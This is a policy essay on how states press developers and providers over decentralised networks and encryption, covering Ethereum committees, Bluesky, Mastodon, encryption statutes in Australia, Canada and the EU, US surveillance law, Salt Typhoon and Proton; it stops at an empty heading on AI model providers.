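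Block building has since become more concentrated. Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026) report in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* that two builders made over 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025. Ethereum's developers scheduled a remedy called FOCIL for late 2026, in which a randomly chosen committee lists transactions that the next block must include, so a single honest member can get a payment through. Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that an attacker could bribe the whole committee for less than €2 a block, since members lose nothing by omitting a transaction. They propose making builders publish what they leave out and voiding the next block if it omits those transactions too, which would make excluding a transaction for long about ten times as expensive. A state could use threats instead of bribes, but it would still have to identify and reach a new committee every 12 seconds.

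### Bluesky in Turkey

The question of who can stop a payment also applies to posts on social networks. Bluesky runs on an open protocol, so other developers can write apps for reading the same posts. In April 2025, weeks after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor set off large protests, Bluesky restricted 72 accounts in Turkey at the government's request. The authorities cited national security and public order for 59 of them.

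Bluesky labelled the accounts for viewers in Turkey instead of deleting them, and its own app hid anything with that label. Independent apps such as Skeets did not apply the Turkish label, so people in Turkey could still read the accounts there, and a Turkish journalist could tell readers how to do so.

However, nearly everyone read Bluesky through the company's own app instead of those, and the company's servers held almost all users' accounts. Turkey had little reason to pursue the small apps while so few people knew about them. If they became popular, it could ask Apple and Google to remove them, as other governments have done with VPNs.

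### Large servers and volunteer hosts

Mastodon has no equivalent company, but its users are also concentrated on a small share of its servers. A 2019 study by Aravindh Raman and colleagues found that a tenth of the servers held almost half the users. Since 2023 the official app has steered newcomers to the server mastodon.social, because choosing among thousands puts people off. An order to that server's operator in Germany would affect far more people than an order to any other operator.

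Matrix, an open protocol for encrypted chat, also has one especially popular server, matrix.org. When its database failed in September 2025, people with accounts there lost service for about a day, while those on other servers could still talk to one another. A court order to close the server would have much the same effect. Such an order would not expose the text of encrypted chats, though the operator sees who belongs to which room and when they write.

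Choosing a smaller server has its own risks. In May 2023 FBI agents searched the home of an administrator of Kolektiva, a Mastodon server popular with activists, over a matter unrelated to the server. They took an unencrypted copy of its database, including users' private messages and email addresses. There was no company lawyer to challenge the seizure. Splitting a network among volunteers limits how much any one seizure reveals, but it also leaves those volunteers to resist a state, possibly without money or legal advice.

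### What decentralisation removes and what it moves

The Tornado Cash pools come closest to refuting premise 2, that every technical protection has dependencies within some state's reach, because no government has found a way to alter or close them. But their users wanted privacy, which also depended on many people using the pools, and a convenient website and relayers helped to attract them.

| System | Dependency that decentralisation removed | Dependency that remains or replaces it |
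|---|---|---|
| Skype before 2012 | A central exchange for calls | The owner, who could redesign the program |
| Tornado Cash | An operator who could freeze the pools | The developers, websites, relayers and other users |
| Ethereum | A payment firm that could refuse a customer | A few builders, if all of them refuse |
| Bluesky | A single app that decides what people see | The company's app and servers, which nearly everyone uses |
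| Mastodon | A company that holds everyone's data | Administrators, each with some users' data |

Erasing such a system is much harder than removing the Navalny app was for Russia, but a state can often get most people to stop using it by putting pressure on the targets listed in the right-hand column. Developers bear the worst of this pressure because they are easy to identify and, once they have given up control, cannot hand it over to make the pressure stop.

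## Legal limits on orders to weaken encryption

The developers of Tornado Cash ended up in court even though they had given up control of their code. People in their position need a law that limits what officials may demand or punish. Premise 4 of the argument is that law and politics can make coercion harder for a state. Several legislatures have tried to write such limits for encryption, and the effect of each text depends heavily on a few words and on who interprets them.

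### Clipper and the export rules

In the 1990s, the US government gave up the Clipper Chip, which came with spare keys for the authorities, and export controls that classed strong encryption as a munition. For years, those controls had generally let companies sell software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

Technical flaws hurt the export rules more than they hurt Clipper. Matt Blaze's 1994 attack exploited the checksum Clipper used to check each call's key record, which had only 65,536 possible values. A computer could find a fake record that passed in about 42 minutes on average. This embarrassed the government but did not expose anyone's calls. The export rules' 40-bit limit on keys did expose people. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

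The best-known lawsuit came from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A district judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The suit probably gave officials a reason to settle the matter by regulation, but it left no binding appeals ruling.

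Industry seems to have had the most influence on export controls. Software firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and by 1999 a bill to lift most of the controls had more than 250 sponsors in the House, over half its members. The White House announced that September that it would relax the controls.

The government adopted the Clipper chip as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, despite the campaigners' petition against it. Clipper failed because hardly anyone outside the government bought it. Campaigners had made the spare keys notorious, which must have hurt sales, but foreign customers had their own reasons not to buy the chip.

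The government dropped a product and rewrote some regulations, but neither retreat produced a statute, so a later administration could have reversed both. The encryption clause in CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, is the main limit Congress enacted in that period.

### Australia's "systemic weakness"

When the Australian government announced in 2017 that it wanted access to encrypted messages, reporters asked Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull whether mathematics would allow it. He replied that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act in December 2018, on its last sitting day of the year. The Act created three instruments:

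- a technical assistance request, which a provider may refuse;
- a technical assistance notice, which compels a provider to use an ability it already has;
- a technical capability notice, which compels it to build a new one.

None of them may require a provider to build a "systemic weakness" or "systemic vulnerability" into a form of electronic protection, or prevent the provider from repairing one. The prohibition expressly covers building a new ability to decrypt and doing anything that makes systemic methods of encryption less effective.

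The Act's definitions weaken this strong wording. A weakness is systemic if it affects "a whole class of technology", but not if someone introduces it selectively into devices or services connected with a particular person. The Act still forbids a selective weakness if it is likely to endanger information held by someone else, by creating a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access it.

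Suppose an Australian notice told Larkpost to send a version of the app that copies messages to the police, but only to Ana's phone. Police with a warrant are not an unauthorised third party, so it probably wouldn't matter that they would also read Ben's messages to her. Larkpost would have to argue that the altered app might leak, as Apple argued about the San Bernardino software. The government would answer that Larkpost could lock the file to Ana's phone and keep it secure. The Act does not specify how large a risk must be to count as "material", or whether a "class of technology" means all phones, all iPhones or all copies of Larkpost.

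Apple told the Australian parliament that encryption is simply mathematics and that weakening it for anyone weakens it for everyone. This is true of a master key, but a modified app on one phone doesn't change the mathematics. A better objection is that the company would have to build a delivery method that works on any customer, and that each use is judged separately under the Act.

Australian ministers had some grounds for the Assistance and Access Act 2018. The country's domestic intelligence agency said that encryption hindered nine out of ten of its priority investigations, and the Act does at least prohibit orders that would require a provider to build a systemic weakness into its encryption.

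A provider that doubts a capability notice can ask for two assessors, a technical expert and a retired judge, to report on whether the notice breaches the limit. But disclosing a notice is a crime, so the public would not learn how the assessors had interpreted "systemic weakness". James Renwick, then the official who reviewed Australia's security laws, recommended in 2020 that an independent tribunal should approve the compulsory notices. Police reports for the early years list only voluntary requests, and no court is known to have interpreted the phrase, so it is still unclear how much it protects providers.

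### Canada's "systemic vulnerability"

The first part of Bill C-22 gives Canadian police new investigative powers, and the second lets the government impose capability orders on providers. Members of the House of Commons completed the committee study, report stage and final vote on 18 June 2026, with 30 minutes for the committee's clause-by-clause review, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026). Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* reports that the governing Liberals cut off debate and dismissed privacy concerns.

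The Senate took longer. Its national security committee voted on 19 amendments in November and approved 11. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, points out that the government supported eight of those. The other three passed over the objections of the bill's sponsor, Senator Baltej Dhillon:

| Amendment | Committee vote |
|---|---|
| Ministers must be satisfied that each obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate | 10–2 |
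| A revised definition of "systemic vulnerability" | 8–5 |
| An annual report on orders for subscriber information | 7–6 |

The definition of a systemic vulnerability matters because the bill, like the Australian Act, bars orders that would create one. Two changes help providers. They no longer have to base a claim of risk on recognised international technical standards, and the definition now also covers the alteration of data. But it still excludes risks that relate only to people subject to a warrant.

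That exclusion is defensible because every wiretap makes its target less secure, so a bar with no exception would forbid interception altogether. But the meaning of "only" is unclear when the wiretap is software. If Larkpost builds an altered app for Ana, the risk on the day of the order is arguably hers alone. Everybody also faces the risk that someone later steals the tool or another government demands it, but Larkpost would struggle to prove that future risk. The Canadian and Australian texts therefore leave much the same gap, and a state with a single suspect most wants to use it.

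On 3 December, the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to close the gap. It would have prevented the government from using the second part of the bill to make a provider decrypt information, or circumvent, remove or weaken any electronic protection, including end-to-end encryption. According to *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026), senators defeated the amendment by 49 votes to 13, with seven abstentions, then passed the bill by 58 to 6.

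The title of Geist's article comes from an exchange in that debate. Senator Tony Dean said the amendment would erode powers the police had wanted for more than two decades, and was unnecessary because the bill does not touch end-to-end encryption. Senator Paula Simons asked how it could be both harmful and redundant, and Dean answered that he obviously believed it could.

Both of his statements are defensible. Woo's wording would have covered data for which the provider holds the keys, such as an ordinary cloud backup, as well as end-to-end encryption. The amendment would have reduced police access to that data but might have changed nothing for Signal's messages. A narrower amendment, limited to encryption whose keys the provider does not have, would have been harder to oppose given Dean's own account of the bill. Dhillon's objection that the amendment would return the country to "step one"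 was weaker, since he accepted under questioning that it would not affect the metadata storage rules or the new police powers in the first part.

Supporters also appealed to American law. Senator Pierre Dalphond noted that the bill's decryption clause follows CALEA, and asked why Canada should demand less of Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Signal than the United States does. Geist replies that CALEA does not cover messaging services, so Canada copied the clause's wording into a law that covers many more companies.

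A limit on weakening encryption also does not protect data that encryption never hid, such as metadata. The version of the bill the House passed lets the government require providers to keep metadata for up to six months. Officials told senators that limiting this requirement to metadata that companies already collect would undermine one of the bill's main goals, and the committee rejected an amendment that would have done so. An attempt to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie. Richard Burchill, an assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, said that a provider whose business model excludes collecting metadata "becomes problematic" for the bill's purpose.

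Signal is such a provider, and a Canadian order could make it start keeping records without affecting its encryption keys. Dhillon called retention essential to the bill. Geist notes that Bill C-2, the government's previous attempt at such a law, had no retention requirement.

The amended bill went back to the House, which may accept the Senate's changes, reject them or propose others. Geist considers the most important amendment to be the requirement that obligations be necessary and proportionate. The government opposed that amendment, so it is the one most likely to be rejected. On 7 December, *Bill C-22 Explained* (Murray, 2026) still described the bill as proposed law.

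### Podchasov v. Russia

A parliament can change its own safeguards, so defenders of encryption also rely on human rights law, which is harder to amend. The strongest ruling in their favor is *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided unanimously on 13 February 2024.

Anton Podchasov used Telegram. When the Russian security service demanded the means to decrypt six users' messages in 2017, he and others challenged the order in Russian courts, which refused to hear them because the order was addressed to Telegram. The human rights court found that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life, although nobody had shown that the authorities had read anything he wrote. The judges objected to three features of Russian law:

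- Providers had to store the contents of everyone's communications for six months and related data for a year, whether or not anyone was under suspicion.
- The security services could get direct access to the stored data, without having to show the provider a court's authorisation.
- Providers had to be able to decrypt what they stored, including end-to-end encrypted messages.

The court accepted that Telegram could not open the secret chats of six people without weakening encryption for all its users. It also considered that encryption protects people and businesses against hacking, fraud and identity theft, and that the police have other methods, such as examining seized devices. It therefore found that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate to its aim.

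The *Podchasov* ruling depends on the premise that weakening encryption for one user weakens it for everyone. A government that can alter one suspect's app, or add a silent participant to one chat, will argue that this affects nobody else and that the ruling does not apply. The court did not have to decide whether a targeted method would also be unlawful, because Russia had not proposed one.

The judgment had no effect in Russia, which had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, in March 2022 after invading Ukraine. That June, Russia passed a law against carrying out the court's later judgments. Its regulator blocked Signal six months after *Podchasov*.

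The ruling matters more in practice in the 46 countries that remain members. British judges must take the court's decisions into account, though they need not follow them, and Apple plans to rely on the same convention in its case about the technical capability notice. The Home Office can reply that Russia's law exposed the entire population to the security services, while a British notice discloses nothing without a warrant.

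### The European Union's child abuse regulation

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order a messaging service to search its users' communications for child abuse images and for grooming, meaning adults' attempts to approach children for sex. The proposal, which opponents named "Chat Control", made no exception for end-to-end encrypted services.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both had to agree to the EU's proposed regulation on child sexual abuse material. In November 2023, Parliament decided that only a judicial authority should be able to order scanning, as a last resort and for a limited time, and that encrypted messages should be exempt. The Council could not settle on a position until 26 November 2025, when it dropped mandatory scanning and asked for a permanent right for companies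 to scan voluntarily.

EU privacy law generally forbids providers to inspect private messages, so voluntary scanning needs its own legal basis. A temporary regulation had provided one since 2021, but in March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and it lapsed on 3 April.

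The Council then revived the extension by a route that its own chair called unprecedented. According to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), governments considered adopting a formal position on a proposal that the Parliament had already rejected. They adopted one on 2 July, which raised the majority the Parliament needed to reject the extension. In March, a simple majority of the votes cast had been enough. In a second reading, the Parliament can reject or amend the Council's text only with an absolute majority, 361 of its 720 members. Otherwise, the text becomes law as it stands.

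On 9 July enough members voted to amend it. The resulting regulation excludes any message that "is, has been or will be" end-to-end encrypted. "Will be" applies to messages on the sender's phone before encryption, and "has been" applies to messages on the recipient's phone after decryption. Without those words, a company could scan a photo on either phone and claim that it had never scanned an encrypted message.

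The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) also includes a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, saying that nothing in the regulation should be read as weakening end-to-end encryption. The recital's stated reason is that criminals could exploit any weakness. The article on encryption gives no reason, so it would still apply if engineers designed an access system that criminals could not exploit.

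This regulation makes an exception to the general ban on inspecting messages. The exception does not cover encrypted messages, so the ban still applies to them. However, a member state can pass its own law restricting the confidentiality of communications for criminal investigations, within the limits of EU fundamental rights.

The governments accepted the exclusion reluctantly. The European Commission (2026) supported it only as an exceptional and strictly temporary measure. Its support mattered because the Council would have needed unanimity to approve an amendment that the Commission opposed. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France called the wording very broad and asked colleagues to keep it separate from the permanent law, but agreed to it so that companies could resume reporting abuse. The regulation runs until 3 April 2028.

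Negotiators on the permanent law used different wording. In June the Council's chair described the draft as covering encrypted communications, with a clause stating that it creates no obligation to decrypt data or give access to it. This is weaker than an exclusion, though press reports treated it as one. A provider could still choose to scan messages on users' phones without breaking the regulation, and a government could still pressure it to do so. By late November, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the negotiators had provisionally taken encrypted content out of scope.

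The scanning of everything else remained in dispute. The Parliament wanted searches limited to particular users and approved in advance by a judge, while at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Council was apparently considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators.

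The talks ended on 8 December without an agreement. Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal*, blames the governments, which he says refused even an offer to leave the temporary rules unchanged until 2028 and pass the uncontroversial parts of the law, including measures to prevent abuse. Breyer is a former member of the Parliament who has campaigned against the proposal for years, so his account of who was to blame deserves some caution. The Belgian broadcaster BRF confirms in *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* that the talks failed and adds that child protection groups such as Child Focus are pressing for stricter controls.

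### Whether advocacy changed these texts

Campaigners claim some of the credit in Europe. After an earlier round of talks failed in September 2026, Breyer thanked civil society for its pressure and the Parliament for its firmness in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026). dig.watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* attributes the removal of mandatory scanning in 2025 to repeated deadlock and public opposition from privacy advocates.

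In late summer 2025, a Danish engineer's website made it easy to email every member of the European Parliament, and offices in Brussels complained about the volume. In early October, Germany's justice minister said her country would not agree to scanning private messages without suspicion. By the end of the month Denmark, which was chairing the Council of the EU, had dropped mandatory scanning. This timing is consistent with public pressure having influenced the decision.

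But Germany had also resisted earlier versions, before that website existed. Its vote matters a lot in the Council because four or more states with over 35% of the EU's population can block a law, and Germany has about 19%. The emails may have kept a new German government from changing its mind, or they may have had no effect because it would have refused anyway.

Other explanations compete with campaigning:

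- **Legal advice.** The Council's own lawyers warned in April 2023 that orders to scan everyone's messages would probably violate fundamental rights. Ministers who expected to lose in court had a reason to retreat that owed nothing to public opinion.
- **Industry.** ACT's *policymakers can protect children without breaking the internet* (2026), from an app developers' association that has received much of its funding from Apple, asked for an interim measure to make voluntary scanning lawful again, which the July regulation delivered. It also asked for the permanent law to rule out any detection that would require breaking end-to-end encryption, and the Parliament wrote a similar exclusion into the July regulation. Another technology lobby, CCIA Europe, pressed for encryption too, as Euronews (2025) reported.
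- **Bargaining position.** Once the old rules had lapsed, governments needed a new text quickly and the Parliament did not. France's statement comes close to admitting that it accepted the exclusion for this reason.

Canada is a rough comparison. Civil liberties groups, law professors and Signal made similar arguments there, and Signal repeated that it would not comply, but Woo's amendment won about a fifth of the votes cast. The Canadian government controlled the timetable and faced no deadline. Its opponents needed a majority to add words, whereas opponents of mandatory scanning in the Council needed only a minority to block it.

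Arguments seem to have had some influence in Canada. Ten of the twelve senators who voted on the test of necessity and proportionality supported it, although the sponsor and police witnesses opposed it. Campaigning can also help those seeking more state power. Canadian police have lobbied for C-22's powers for over twenty years and have now nearly won them.

The record suggests that advocacy helps most when it strengthens those who can already refuse, such as a blocking group of governments or a parliament that a deadline favours. The evidence is too thin to say how much difference it makes. In early December, Breyer (2026) publicised an open letter from nearly 600 scientists in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, and the talks collapsed a week later. The letter may not have mattered, since the two sides were already stuck on the same question in June.

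### Which wording holds best

| Text | Protective words | Opening left |
|---|---|---|
| US wiretap law, 1994 | A carrier need not decrypt unless it supplied the encryption and has what it needs to decrypt | Applies to carriers, not messaging apps |
| Australia, 2018 | No "systemic weakness" | A weakness aimed at one person |
| Canada, as the Senate passed it | No "systemic vulnerability" | Risks that relate only to people under warrant; stored metadata |
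| Canada, Woo's defeated amendment | No order to decrypt or to weaken any electronic protection | Other laws; stored metadata |
| EU temporary regulation, 2026 | Does not apply where end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" | National laws |
| EU permanent draft, June 2026 | No obligation to decrypt or give access | Scanning that a company agrees to |

The safest wording ties the limit to a fact an engineer can check. Larkpost can find out in minutes whether it has the keys to Ana's messages or its app encrypts them end to end. Whether a weakness is "systemic" is a question of degree. A company under a secret order has to argue that question against officials who can fine it, without outside experts or earlier public rulings.

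CALEA's clause is the best evidence for this view. It has lasted 32 years, including through the dispute over the San Bernardino phone, after which two senators circulated a draft bill to make companies hand over readable data. The bill never reached a vote. Judge Orenstein could rely on the clause without hearing evidence about degrees of risk. However, the clause may have lasted partly because it is narrow, since a rule that had protected every messaging app since 1994 would have met much stronger opposition from the police.

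Precise wording also has a weakness, because it makes the tradeoffs obvious to everyone. Woo's amendment was clear enough for senators to know what they would be giving up, and they voted it down. The vaguer term "systemic vulnerability" passed, probably in part because a police officer and a privacy lawyer can each interpret it in their own favor.

The European Parliament got around this problem by attaching a precise exclusion to a permission to scan private messages, which governments badly wanted. Letting the regulation expire in April 2028 without a replacement would do the exclusion little harm, because the permission would lapse too and the older ban on inspecting private messages would again cover all of them, encrypted or not. The exclusion is in serious danger only if governments win a permanent law with looser wording, and France has already asked that the temporary text not be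 treated as a model.

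## Legal protection without technical protection

The European Parliament's exclusion protects people whose messages are already end-to-end encrypted. Anyone who sends ordinary email, or stores files under keys that a company holds, depends on laws that limit what a state may take. Defenders of encryption argue that this is more dangerous, because legal protection is brittle too. A statute can hold for years against the abuses its drafters foresaw, then fail when officials reinterpret it, an intruder uses the access it requires, or a new government changes it.

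### The phone records programme

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by Edward Snowden, that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records showed numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which required the records to be "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. But officials had persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side, that everybody's records were relevant because the agency might later find something useful among them.

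The court's judges had been renewing the programme since 2006. According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2014), none of them wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until 29 August 2013, twelve weeks after the leak.

Secrecy had also blocked the usual ways of correcting a bad interpretation. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related power, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the phone records programme but could not reveal it. According to The Intercept (2026), he tried in 2013 to make the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, acknowledge it by asking whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered "No, sir."

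The law worked better once the programme was public. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, concluded that section 215 did not authorise it. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously agreed in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). The judges noted, in a passage quoted by the law firm Steptoe, that the government had conceded that most of the records were not directly relevant. They called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015. The legal limit had therefore failed for seven years, and it took effect again only because a contractor broke the law to disclose the programme.

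End-to-end encryption would not have hidden these records, because a phone company has to know whom to connect. A calling service that keeps no list of who called whom, such as Signal, would have helped.

### What section 702 still allows

Section 702 also covers the content of communications. It let intelligence agencies target foreigners believed to be abroad without a court order for each one. The surveillance court approved the general procedures once a year, and the government then sent directives to American providers. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI may search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant.

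Congress last renewed the section for a substantial period in April 2024 and wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for such searches into law. The FBI counted 119,383 searches in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, so rules of this kind seem to have had a real effect, although the count rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025. The same renewal let the government compel anyone with "access" to communications to help. Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues that the Biden administration had promised to use this provision only in narrow, secret circumstances, but that the promise does not bind President Trump.

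Congress let section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026 after two short extensions, but collection continued because existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year in March, so the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that some members of Congress expected a legal challenge, but the surveillance court ruled in 2008 that an expired predecessor to section 702 still bound a provider.

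Once the March approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be much stricter than the current rule. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before January. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

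The March approval is itself secret. Wyden says that the judge found major compliance problems, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that they concerned the filtering tools agencies use to go through raw data. In September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government had missed the legal deadline for releasing the opinion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for it on 24 November. Wyden also says that several administrations have relied on another secret interpretation of section 702, which he is allowed to describe only in a classified letter. The public cannot check this claim, but he gave a similar warning before the 2013 disclosures and was right.

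Encryption protects people whom the proposed legal reforms leave out. The warrant that campaigners want would apply only to searches for Americans' messages, so it would not help a Larkpost customer in Taipei. User-held keys protect her as well as a customer in Texas. People under surveillance are not told and cannot sue, which leaves companies to object on their behalf, and Wyden doubts that large technology firms now have the will to do so. With user-held keys, Larkpost cannot decrypt stored messages for the government even if its managers want to.

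However, a section 702 directive can demand all the "assistance necessary" for the collection. Officials might interpret that phrase to include changing Larkpost's app, and the public might not learn whether a judge had agreed.

### Salt Typhoon and the carriers' wiretap systems

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers had broken into several American carriers. The hackers, part of a group called Salt Typhoon, might have had access for months to the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, requires carriers to support these wiretaps. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) describes wide agreement that the group works for the Chinese government and has links to its Ministry of State Security.

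In November 2024 the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that the hackers had taken three kinds of material:

- customers' call records, in large numbers;
- the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics;
- information that American investigators had requested under court orders.

By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected carriers. The *New York Times* reported that the hackers had obtained an almost complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. China could have used it to learn which of its spies the United States had discovered.

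The hackers seem to have entered mainly through poorly protected routers and stolen passwords, so this case does not show that CALEA let them in. At one carrier, a single administrator's account could control more than 100,000 routers. Carriers would have held call records even without a wiretap law, but CALEA made every carrier keep a system for copying calls and a record of whom the police were watching, which were especially valuable to the intruders. Earlier, in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the dormant wiretap functions in Vodafone's Greek exchanges to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

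Every legal condition on American wiretaps stayed in force throughout. A judge still had to approve each wiretap, but a foreign intelligence service can act without that approval. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar gap. Federal agencies had restricted three Chinese state-owned carriers, but a House investigation found that the carriers still had equipment and data centre space in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

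Officials turned to a technical remedy in December 2024, when CISA advised people in senior government and political positions to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, such as Signal. Signal also keeps call details out of the carrier's billing records, though the carrier can see that the phone is connected to Signal. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, by which it means encryption that still lets a provider answer a warrant. That would stop a thief who taps the carrier, but attackers would then target the provider's means of access.

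The legal remedy lasted less than a year. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the government had been warned four years earlier of a "perilous" situation in the national networks. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against intruders. In November 2025 the commission, under a new majority, withdrew the ruling, arguing that it was unlawful and that carriers had agreed to improve their security voluntarily.

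### Three agreements on European data

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The European Commission can declare a country's protection adequate, and it has done so three times for American companies that promise to follow certain rules.

| Agreement | Dates | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 to October 2015 | Struck down, because American authorities could get general access to the content of communications and Europeans had no legal remedy |
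| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | Struck down, because surveillance under section 702 went beyond what was strictly necessary and the official who handled complaints could not bind the agencies |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Upheld by the EU's General Court in September 2025; the challenger appealed |

Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, started the first case with a complaint about Facebook a few weeks after Snowden's disclosures. He won twice at the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. These rulings are the strongest form of legal protection, but for about 19 of the past 26 years companies sent data under agreements that the court later found invalid. Nobody could take back the data that American agencies had already collected. Transfers continued after the rulings because companies switched to standard contracts, which EU law also allows. In 2023 the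 Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for relying on these contracts.

The present framework depends on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits American surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and sets up a review court for complaints from Europeans. It asks PCLOB, the board that had rejected the phone records programme, to check that the agencies follow the new rules. Any president can revoke an executive order without Congress.

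President Trump has left the order in place, but in January 2025 he removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only one member when a quorum requires three. Senator Wyden's office noted in 2026 that the board still had only one member. It also criticised a report she had just published, which it described as favouring more warrantless surveillance.

The General Court did not consider the dismissals when it upheld the framework, because it judged the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023, when the board had its members. Philippe Latombe, the French legislator who brought the case, appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The lapse of section 702 could eventually help the Commission, since orders for individual targets would address much of that court's earlier objection. A renewal without reforms would remove that argument.

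In 2021, Europe's data protection regulators considered whether technical measures could make up for inadequate American law. They decided that encryption works if a European company only stores data in the United States and keeps the keys in Europe. They could think of no effective measure for cases where the American company needs to read the data to process it. This kind of protection is therefore unavailable for many services people buy. In 2025, an American court ordered the provider of one such service, an AI chatbot, to preserve users' chats.

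### Proton and Swiss law

Proton offered its email customers both kinds of protection, encryption and Swiss law. In 2021, French police investigating climate activists who had occupied buildings in Paris asked for Swiss help identifying the person behind a Proton account. The Swiss authorities ordered Proton to record the account's IP address. Proton had stated on its website that it kept no such logs by default. It began logging the account, handed over the address and some details of the device, and removed the statement from its website. It said it had no way to appeal.

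Swiss law gave the activist some protection. French police could not give Proton orders directly, and the Swiss authorities would have refused their request if the alleged conduct had not also been a crime in Switzerland. But the activist's IP address had been safe only because nobody had yet ordered Proton to record it. Proton could not read the stored emails, which were encrypted, and did not hand them over. However, messages from people who use other email services normally reach Proton's servers in readable form before Proton encrypts them, so it would be harder for Proton to say it could not comply with an order to copy them on arrival.

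In October 2021 Proton won a ruling that email services are not telecommunications providers under Swiss surveillance law, which spared it the duty to retain data about all its users. The government's 2025 proposal would largely undo that victory. Services with more than 5,000 users would have to identify them, and the largest would also have to keep connection data for six months. Providers would have to remove encryption they had applied themselves, except end-to-end encryption between users. The government proposed to make these changes by ordinance, which does not require a vote in parliament. The plan drew wide opposition and prompted Proton to start moving its servers abroad.

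If the rules took effect as proposed, Proton could no longer say that it holds no records of who its users are, but it could still say that it cannot read their stored mail.

### What each kind of protection adds

A change in the law can expose messages sent before the change. If Larkpost has stored ten years of readable messages and parliament repeals the statute protecting them, police can immediately ask for all of them. Suppose the chance of repeal is 10% each year. A message that Larkpost keeps in readable form for ten years then has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of still being stored when the repeal happens. If Larkpost deletes messages after one year, the chance falls to 10%.

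If only Ana and Ben hold the keys, the same repeal gives police the account records but none of the stored text. To get the text, the state has to force the provider to release an altered app. Technical protection limits how much is lost when the law fails, and it also protects against foreign spies and dishonest officials who would ignore the law anyway.

Only a legal limit can make the order for the altered app unlawful and give Larkpost's lawyer grounds to refuse it. The wiretap law's encryption clause similarly gave Judge Orenstein grounds to reject the government's request to Apple. A legal limit also lets judges declare a programme unlawful once somebody has exposed it, as they did with the phone records programme.

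Companies need to read some of the data they hold. A bank has to read its customers' balances, and a phone company has to know where to send a call. Technical design can shorten how long a company keeps these records, but their main protection is a legal rule about who may ask for them.

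## AI model providers under government pressure

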